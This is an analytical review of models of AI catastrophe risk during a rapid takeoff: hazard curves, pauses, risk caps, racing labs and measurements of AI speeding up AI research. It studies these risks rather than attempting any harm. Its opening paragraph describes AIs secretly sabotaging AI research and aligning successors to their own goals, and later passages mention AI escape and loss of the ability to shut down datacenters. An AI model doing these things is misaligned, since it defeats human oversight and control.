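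There is also a case for placing more of the danger early. The AI Futures Project worries about the point when AIs can sabotage AI research and align the next model to themselves. If one did this undetected, each later model might inherit its goals. People might not lose control until the end of the takeoff, but the event that determined the outcome would have happened much earlier. A hazard curve for the decisive mistake could then peak well before a curve for the takeover.

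Whether danger is spread evenly over capability depends on the scale used to measure capability. Equal steps on Gan's index multiply research productivity by equal factors. Someone could just as reasonably measure capability by research productivity itself, from 1 at the start to 10 at the end, and spread the danger evenly over that scale. Then 76 percent of the danger would fall in the upper half of Gan's index, almost exactly what he assumes. So his assumption is not extreme, and any choice of q requires judgment, including one that spreads the danger evenly over his index.

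A less visible assumption also steepens the curve. Gan sets state and step hazard equal at every date on the full-speed path. Step hazard per month rises with the speed of progress, so state hazard must rise with speed too. Before any protection, the monthly danger of having the current model in use grows about 1,200-fold over the takeoff, and a factor of 28 in that growth comes only from matching the accelerating pace. But this danger should depend on what the model can do, not on how quickly its developer reached that level.

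Suppose instead that the state hazard per month, after protection, rises ninefold over the capability range regardless of speed, and still makes up half of the total. The late hazard is then about 7 times the early one instead of 15. If the state hazard is constant and the step hazard spreads evenly over capability, the late hazard is 2.6 times the early one instead of 5.2. In both cases the curve still bends upward, but about half as much. Acceleration raises the monthly step hazard by fitting more steps into each month, but it has no such effect on the state hazard, which accrues with time. How sharply the curve bends therefore depends on how much of the danger is step risk, which nobody has measured.

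### What happens after month 18

At the end of the takeoff, the hazard falls from 1.20 a month to zero, because Gan assumes that an AI still under control could then help make its successors safe. This is the strongest form of the "time of perils" hypothesis, since the danger vanishes when it is highest.

Gan also tests versions in which some danger remains. Capability stops at the top-expert level, so there is no further step hazard. The state hazard continues at some fraction of its final level and halves about every 8 months as safety research goes on. Gan lowers the hazard throughout so that the takeoff and its aftermath together still carry a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The table shows the resulting risk curves at full speed.

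| Danger after the takeoff | By month 18 | By month 30 | By month 42 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A quarter of the cumulative hazard | 65% | 72% | 74% | 75% |
| State hazard continues from its final level | 21% | 62% | 71% | 75% |

In the last row, 83 percent of the cumulative hazard comes after the takeoff. (Gan finds 82 percent in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, where the developer spends more on safety.) The risk curve is steepest around the end of the takeoff in all three cases. But by month 18 the probability reaches 75 percent in the first case and 21 percent in the last, although the two end at the same total.

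Lowering the hazard to keep the total at 75 percent hides how much the baseline depends on the danger ending suddenly. If the takeoff itself carries a 75 percent risk, the state hazard just before the end is 0.60 a month. If it then only halved every 8 months, it would add 6.9 to the cumulative hazard, and catastrophe would be almost certain. Anyone who accepts the baseline takeoff and still expects a 25 percent chance of survival must believe something removes the danger within weeks.

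An aligned AI that outperforms every human expert might be able to do that, by finding flaws in deployed systems and helping people shut down the unsafe ones. But the assumption also requires people to trust the right AI and act on its advice almost at once, in the same weeks when they had been most likely to lose control.

Even the versions with continuing danger may be too optimistic. They assume that capability stops permanently at the top-expert level, but a developer with such an AI would have strong reasons to use it to build a better one, and each further advance would add new step hazard. They also assume that safety research stays as productive as before, which makes the hazard fall steadily, so they do not cover a hazard that levels off and persists for decades.

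The end of the takeoff may also be a poor place to stop measuring risk, because a takeover is hard to date. The AI Futures Project expects a takeover to involve many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. An early threshold for dating it would be "The CEO can no longer turn off their own datacenter". A late one would be the death of more than a billion people, which might come long after governments had lost the ability to intervene.

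The choice of which event to plot matters more here than in a model that spans decades. If the early threshold came three months before the late one, the curve for the early event could be at 75 percent while the curve for the late event was at 29 percent.

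## How safety research and competition change the simulated curve

Neither safety research nor rivals affect Gan's full-speed baseline. Both start to matter when a developer moves at another speed.

### What a month of delay does

Slowing down has two opposite effects. The developer reaches each later level of capability with more safety knowledge, which lowers the hazard there. It also spends more months at each level, and each month carries the state hazard of the models in use. Gan weighs the two for a short pause, after which the developer resumes the same path at the same pace:

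hazard saved per month of pause = safety yield × hazard still ahead − current state hazard

The safety yield is the amount of safety knowledge that a month of research adds. If research adds none, the first term is zero and a pause of this kind only adds danger. At Gan's yield of 0.086 a month, a pause lowers total risk only if the hazard still ahead is more than 11.6 times the current monthly state hazard.

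The table applies the formula to the full-speed path.

| Month the pause starts | Hazard still ahead | Saved by learning, per month | Added by waiting, per month | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.914 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A one-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. Starting just before month 16, a pause raises the probability instead, even though two thirds of the hazard is still ahead, because the current model has become so dangerous to keep in use. If the developer moves its research compute into safety during the pause, it learns roughly twice as fast, but pausing still starts to raise the probability at month 16.7.

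A developer can also slow down without stopping. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals sets minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. In Gan's version, this leaves 7.7 percent of compute for capability research and stretches the takeoff from 18 to 30 months. If safety research works as well as he assumes, the rule cuts the risk from 75 percent to about 16 percent. If the research achieves nothing, the rule raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

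An early pause can lower the risk even when nobody learns anything during it, because compute keeps growing and the developer later passes through the dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the developer waits but removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the risk to about 70 percent. Pauses that start after month 12.8 raise the risk. If hurried steps are riskier (a ζ above 1), catching up after the pause could cancel the benefit.

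In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), an earlier attempt to value delay, McAleese assumed that the risk falls in a straight line from 50 percent, by 1 percentage point a year. The fiftieth year of research then reduces the risk by as much as the first, and the risk reaches zero in 2072. If each year instead removed 2 percent of the remaining risk, the first year's reduction would be the same, but the risk after 50 years would still be 18 percent.

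In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as a year of other dangers would lower it. That time depends on how AI risk is assumed to fall. If other dangers amount to 0.1 percent a year and AI risk falls in a straight line, it is best to wait until no AI risk is left. If AI risk falls by the same proportion each year, the best time to launch is when it is down to about 5 percent, which takes more than a century.

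### How productive is safety research?

Nobody has measured the safety yield. Gan derives his figure from the AI Futures Project's guess that its proposed legal limit on each company's risk would cut the takeoff risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent. He models the limit as a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held constant, and solves for the yield that brings the risk down to 40 percent. A year at that yield divides every later hazard by 2.8, which reduces the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds 0.02, and the total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40 percent risk.

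The 40 percent figure is therefore a target Gan fitted the model to, not a finding, so it would be circular to cite it as evidence that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan varies the yield and keeps every other input the same.

| Safety yield, relative to the fitted value | Risk at full speed | Risk after a 12-month pause at the start |
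|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.7% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| 1.25 | 63.0% | 25.1% |
| 1.5 | 51.1% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 5.8% |

Any yield in this range is consistent with current knowledge, so the height of the simulated curve is very uncertain even if the rest of the model is right.

A higher yield from safety research also flattens the curve. At the fitted yield, the hazard rises 255-fold during the takeoff. By Gan's formulas, it would rise 54-fold at double the yield and 1,200-fold if the research achieved nothing. The average hazard in the upper half of the capability range would be about 15 times that in the lower half at the fitted yield, 9 times at double the yield, and 25 times if the research achieved nothing. Even at double the yield, the hazard is still climbing steeply when the takeoff ends.

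### When a pause is worth most

In Gan's simulation, the best time for a long pause is usually the beginning. If the developer pauses for 12 months at the Automated Coder, moves its research compute into safety and then resumes its original path, the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. No later start does better, even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, because the developer takes the earlier steps without the safety research from the pause. Waiting clearly helps only if half of the early safety knowledge also stops working on stronger models. In that case, the best time to start is month 9.2, which leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the beginning.

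Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours a much later pause. He divides the future at the point when developers have a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, but have not yet deployed it. From then on, safety researchers can test the system and use its help, instead of studying only its weaker predecessors. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause for a few months or years before deploying the system. In some, it is also best to build the system quickly so that the period of rapid safety progress starts sooner.

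His results also show that the longest delays come when safety research progresses moderately slowly. If progress is very fast, the risk soon falls far enough to launch, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly about where the danger lies during the pause. In Bostrom's model, the danger from AGI comes at launch, so people who wait face mostly the ordinary risk of dying from disease, ageing and accidents. In Gan's simulation, a powerful model is dangerous as soon as it exists, and a pause near the end is the worst kind. A late pause shrinks the jump in the risk curve if a company can hold the finished system securely, but if the system can escape or be stolen, much of the danger may come during the pause. Bostrom does test a version in which the death rate doubles once AGI is available, and the best pause becomes somewhat shorter.

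They also have different goals. Bostrom wants to maximise the length and quality of life of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if all goes well. An immediate launch with risk x then raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he notes that he left out the question of which timing would minimise existential risk. His dates therefore cannot show when a pause lowers the risk curve most, although his account of how safety progress might speed up and slow down is useful for that purpose. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

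Bostrom himself lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. On the simulated curve, that would mean a longer flat stretch followed by a steeper climb.

### Capping the monthly risk

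The AI Futures Project proposes capping the hazard directly, for example at 1 percent existential risk per company per month, instead of fixing the length of a pause. Gan studies a cap of 0.049 a month for three companies together, with the added rule that no capability milestone may come more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up.

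A ceiling flattens the hazard curve, but the total risk can still be high. A hazard that stayed at this ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent risk. A ceiling can even increase the total risk if safety research is weak, because the developer must wait so long for permission to advance. When Gan sets the yield at a quarter of the fitted value and keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent, his version of the ceiling delays development by 52 months and raises the risk by 20 percentage points.

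Without protection, the final model's state hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it nearly six times. If all compute goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted yield, and reaching the ceiling takes at least 17 months. The 18-month takeoff and the permitted year of delay give the developer 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in Gan's fit, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

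He then constructs a policy called "learn-then-replay" that comes close to this limit. For 12 months the developer puts all its compute into safety research while capability stays at the Automated Coder level. The developer's compute quadruples in that time, so it can then retrace the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety research.

Learn-then-replay works as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value, a threshold Gan calls the policy's productivity bound. At that bound the risk is 8 percent, compared with about 88 percent, by his formulas, for going at full speed with equally weak safety research. The hazard still climbs towards the end under learn-then-replay, but it peaks at 0.049 a month. If safety research is as productive as the fitted value, the total risk is 2 percent.

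This leaves customers without AI services for 30 months. They lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, but only 13 percent of the value over five years, because compute grows and most of the five-year value comes near the end. In a version with a smaller loss, the developer learns for 7.5 months and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years. That version keeps both promises only if the productivity of safety research is at least the fitted value, and at that value the remaining risk is 8 percent.

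The learn-then-replay policy depends on early lessons still applying to much stronger models. If half of the knowledge is lost over the takeoff, the productivity bound rises from 0.69 to 1.07, and the policy would exceed the ceiling even at the fitted yield.

### What competition adds

A company that stopped serving customers for 30 months would probably lose them to a competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds this competition by putting three labs in the simulation. Each chooses a fixed share of compute for capability research and keeps 5 percent for safety. A lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

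Gan asks how large a cut in cumulative hazard the labs would demand to accept another month of delay. If a common rule delays all three equally, no lab loses ground, and the only cost is that profits come a month later. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a cut of 0.0025 is enough. A lab that decides alone counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed adds, so it demands three times as much, or 0.0075. The fear of losing the prize adds another 0.075, which brings the total to about 0.083, or 33 times the figure under a common rule.

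| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row contains inputs, since Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would use half their compute for research. The model therefore shows how much slower and safer the same labs would choose to be under a common rule, but it doesn't show that competition produces a 75 percent risk. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so the gain from coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

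A shared rule changes the shape of the curve as well as its height. Under Gan's formulas, the hazard starts at about 0.0024 a month and falls to about 0.0003 after three to four years, as knowledge accumulates while the models are still weak. It then rises to about 0.012 by the end of the simulation, a hundredth of its peak in the race. About a third of the small total comes in the first year, when researchers have learned least.

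The 69-month figure calls for some scepticism because it assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, growing about 2,900-fold over that period. The labs would use almost none of that compute for research. The third row, which limits the delay to one year, is closer to what governments have discussed, and the risk there is still 47 percent.

Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than a limit on all three. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This drop is 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. The risk also rises with the number of racing labs, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four, where each lab puts all the compute it can into capability research.

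Competition also cancels part of any improvement in safety. At double the fitted yield, the risk would be 31.6 percent if labs kept their old pace. But they have less reason to hold back when the danger is lower, so they speed up and the risk is 44 percent. The same happens if every lab must raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, which lowers the racing risk to 54 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed. He concludes that the accord could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

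### Shorter and longer takeoffs

Gan repeats the exercise for takeoffs that would last 9 to 36 months at full speed. He resets the hazards each time so that full speed carries a 75 percent risk, and he keeps the reward for a head start the same.

| Takeoff at full speed | Takeoff when labs race | Risk when labs race | Takeoff under a common rule | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7 months | 77% | 63 months | 9.8% |
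| 12 months | 9.4 months | 79% | 65 months | 7.9% |
| 18 months | 18 months | 75% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| 24 months | 26 months | 70% | 74 months | 4.8% |
| 36 months | 39 months | 66% | 84 months | 3.8% |

Labs race harder when the takeoff is short. The same danger is spread over fewer months, so each month at a given capability is more dangerous and slowing down adds more exposure. When half of compute goes to research, the learning from a month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.11 in both a 9-month and an 18-month takeoff. The extra exposure cancels 0.064 of that reduction in the 9-month takeoff and 0.026 in the 18-month one.

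The gap between racing and the common rule is large in every row, so it doesn't depend on the 18-month assumption. The risk from racing varies little with the length of the takeoff, but this is weak evidence that length doesn't matter, because Gan fixes the full-speed risk at 75 percent for every length. A real 9-month takeoff might well be more dangerous than a 36-month one.

### When rivals can respond

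In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time. Safety advances at a constant rate, which is slower than the fastest rate at which a firm can advance its AI. The hazard is zero while the most advanced AI stays within the safety threshold, and it rises as that AI moves further past the threshold.

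The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of racing speed. Fudenberg and Koh convert the rising hazard of a race into an equivalent constant hazard and compare it with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

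In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, each firm gains by racing whatever the other does, so they can't sustain a safe pace. Above 1, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between the cutoffs, either racing or the safe pace can persist, and although both firms would prefer the safe pace, neither can bring it about alone.

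In that middle range, the same technology can produce two different risk curves, depending on what the firms expect of each other. If they start level with the safety threshold and expect restraint, the hazard stays at zero. If they expect a race, the gap between capability and safety widens every month, the hazard never falls, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

Faster safety progress makes Fudenberg and Koh's firms more willing to hold back, because keeping pace with safety means giving up less growth. But it makes Gan's labs speed up, because better safety research makes their existing pace less dangerous. The results differ because safety progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model raises a threshold below which there is no danger, while in Gan's it reduces danger by some percentage at every level. Gan's assumption seems closer to present methods, which lower the chance of failure without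 eliminating it.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. For some levels of danger, firms keep cooperating only if the delay before deployment is short enough, so outside monitoring of unreleased models could keep the hazard down even if it didn't improve anyone's safety methods.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry shifts towards speed, which brings AGI sooner and raises the probability of doom if AGI arrives. The jump in the risk curve therefore comes earlier and is larger. In Gan's model, by contrast,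 each new lab brings its own compute and the safety share is fixed, so labs add danger only by moving faster or by adding another source of hazard.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of firms exceeds a critical value, firms race even though each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up that arrival, but whether it raises or lowers the probability of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical value.

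All three models suggest that competition can raise the curve, but they imply different remedies. Gan estimates that one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of the possible gain. That estimate would be too low if rivals responded by restraining themselves too, which Fudenberg and Koh think is possible. Their result requires firms to observe each other well and react quickly.

### A real delay

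On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

That is about 6 percent of the six weeks. A pause normally postpones progress by less than its own length, because the inputs to research keep growing in the meantime. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause at the start postpones the end of the takeoff by only 5.2 months. Anthropic's delay is also narrower than a pause in that model, since the company's smaller-scale research continues, and the delay does not apply to any other company.

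If Gan's fitted yield were right and the extra 2 to 3 days came at the start of the takeoff, they would lower a 75 percent risk by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. The delay could lower the risk by more if the security and alignment work makes the next model safer than it would otherwise be, an effect that an estimate of lost time does not measure.

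## Is AI speeding up AI research? Measurements and estimates

How much a delay achieves and how sharply the risk curve bends both depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. Gan had to assume the size of this effect, and used a tenfold rise in research productivity over the takeoff. In the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators examined a leading AI company's internal data and concluded that AI was probably already speeding up the company's research. Whether that acceleration will continue depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

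### The condition for runaway progress

Economists often describe research with an equation in which the level of software, A, improves at a proportional rate of

g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A measures how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power, R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as software gets better.

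While people do the research, R can grow only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same computers run more or faster AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The rate then becomes c × A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1, stays exponential if it equals 1 and slows if it is less than 1. The ratio is also the number of extra software doublings that eventually result from permanently doubling research effort.

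Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, which means software efficiency doubles every 4.6 months. The table starts from that pace, with β set at 0.5 and the assumption that AI does all the research from then on.

| λ/β | Time for the first thousandfold gain | Time for the second |
|---|---|---|
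| 0.4 | 11.7 years | 94 years |
| 0.8 | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| 1 | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.2 | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 3.6 | 8 months | Under an hour |

Each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the one before if the ratio is 0.8, and 7 percent less time if it is 1.2. The difference is small over the first few doublings but becomes enormous later. The last entry could not happen in practice, because nobody could train and test a model in an hour, let alone a long series of them, so some other limit would have to take over first.

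The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how fast. If β were 0.25, progress would still accelerate at a ratio of 1.2, but the first thousandfold gain would take 3.3 years instead of 2.9.

The range in the table comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden put the ratio between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI first automates AI research, with 1.2 in the middle. By this estimate, runaway progress is slightly more likely than not. The estimate is based on past research by people, however, and may not apply to AI researchers.

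The threshold is also higher while people still do part of the work. If doubling the quality of software raises research effort by only 41 percent, R grows with the square root of A, so the ratio must exceed 2 before progress feeds on itself.

### Can research outrun computing power?

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. A common way to represent this is to combine computing power, K, with labour, L, which includes the work of AI researchers:

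effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ (rho) is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If K stays fixed while labour becomes unlimited, research effort rises 1.8-fold when ρ is −1.2, 5.7-fold when it is −0.4 and about a hundredfold when it is −0.15. Economists' estimates of ρ for labour and capital in the wider economy cover roughly this range, so they are consistent with either a minor speed-up or an explosion.

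Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), he argues that researchers who are short of compute can choose better experiments or run smaller ones. More efficient software also lets them run more experiments on the same chips. He expects bottlenecks to matter more in the later stages of an intelligence explosion than at the start.

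Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily labour can substitute for compute in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. When they count all research compute alike, they find that labour can readily substitute for it. When they instead count how many experiments a developer could run at the scale of the largest models, they find that labour and compute are complements, so extra researchers achieve little without more chips. Which result applies depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models, and four companies over a decade provide too little data to decide that.

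Some newer evidence favours Davidson. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number. The frontier has therefore advanced without an equally large expansion of training runs. But these figures exclude the compute used in the experiments that led to each model, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

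### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on feedback comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff surveys and software efficiency.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thinks AI probably accounts for most of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

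The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this.

Including newer, unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looks only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument harder to sustain.

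METR also gives reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If a normal pace in those years would have been 20 percent faster, for example, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and because the index has sometimes lagged behind models' practical effects.

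Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is contributing.

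Small differences near a factor of 2 matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at that level. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its public August report, Anthropic said the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expects from future models more than what it has observed in current ones.

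### Would the faster pace last?

The pace of AI progress can double without progress becoming self-reinforcing. Suppose new AI tools multiply research effort once, by enough to double the pace, and effort then grows at its old rate. The returns equation implies that the pace will fall back toward normal as software improves and further gains become harder to find. With β at 0.5 and a normal gain of sixfold a year, the pace falls from 2 times normal to 1.5 times in about five months, and to 1.1 times in just under two years.

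To sustain the doubled pace, research effort has to keep growing faster than it used to. That growth could come from better AI, more hiring, or more compute for experiments. The next year of data will therefore be more informative than the past year's average. If progress stays at twice its old rate while hiring and compute grow as before, feedback from better AI is the likely reason. If progress falls back toward its old rate, the tools probably gave research a large but temporary boost.

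METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objects that faster coding only shifts the delay to compute, because ideas still have to wait for computers to test them. His post includes no measurements, but Whitfill and Wu found the same mechanism in one version of their data.

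### What staff and code counts can show

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than benchmarks show. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and is double what staff reported a few months earlier, when they used Claude Mythos 5.

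Self-reports like these have been badly wrong before. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19 percent longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The models have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown itself is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason for caution. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

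Code counts don't rely on self-reports, but they can overstate gains in productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says a similar figure overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold increase, and all of them implied that coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, so the real gain is smaller if AI writes longer programs for the same job. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

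Estimates also depend on what a productivity gain means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (spring 2026) proposes a demanding test for a claimed fourfold gain. The company would have to be just as well off if its technical staff had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post calls this very unlikely. A programmer might write code ten times as fast and still fail the test, because other parts of the job limit overall speed.

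Compute is one of those other parts. If labour increases twelvefold while computing power stays fixed, the formula for research effort with ρ at −0.4 gives only a 2.6-fold increase in effort. Duplicated work would reduce the effect on progress further, to about METR's factor of 2. Employees could therefore be right about their own productivity even though the company's models improve only twice as fast. The match doesn't prove that ρ is −0.4, because exaggerated self-reports would produce the same gap.

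The share of research that AI leads may be a more useful measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, and Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports the first results. Since August, Claude has led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development and taken some part in more than 90 percent. The returns equation for full automation therefore does not yet apply. METR likewise heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though it saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

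### Trends outside one company

Anthropic's figures describe a single developer. Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which compares models from many companies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale so that researchers can compare two models even if they have no benchmarks in common. The more a model's capability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its expected score.

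The best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI. METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take people. This length began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI later compared four measures and found acceleration in three, but warned that it might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

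The acceleration of 2024 is weak evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, because a new training method can speed up progress for a while without any help from AI. The pace has picked up again more recently. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter that month. That is a rise of 20 points in a year, compared with about 14 a year on the trend since September 2024. Two record scores are too few to establish a new trend, since the measured rise depends on when companies release their models.

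How much progress appears also depends on the scale used. Developers first train a model to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how large its errors are. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, a large jump. The later stage of training, in which models learn from rewards, can raise capability a good deal without changing the loss.

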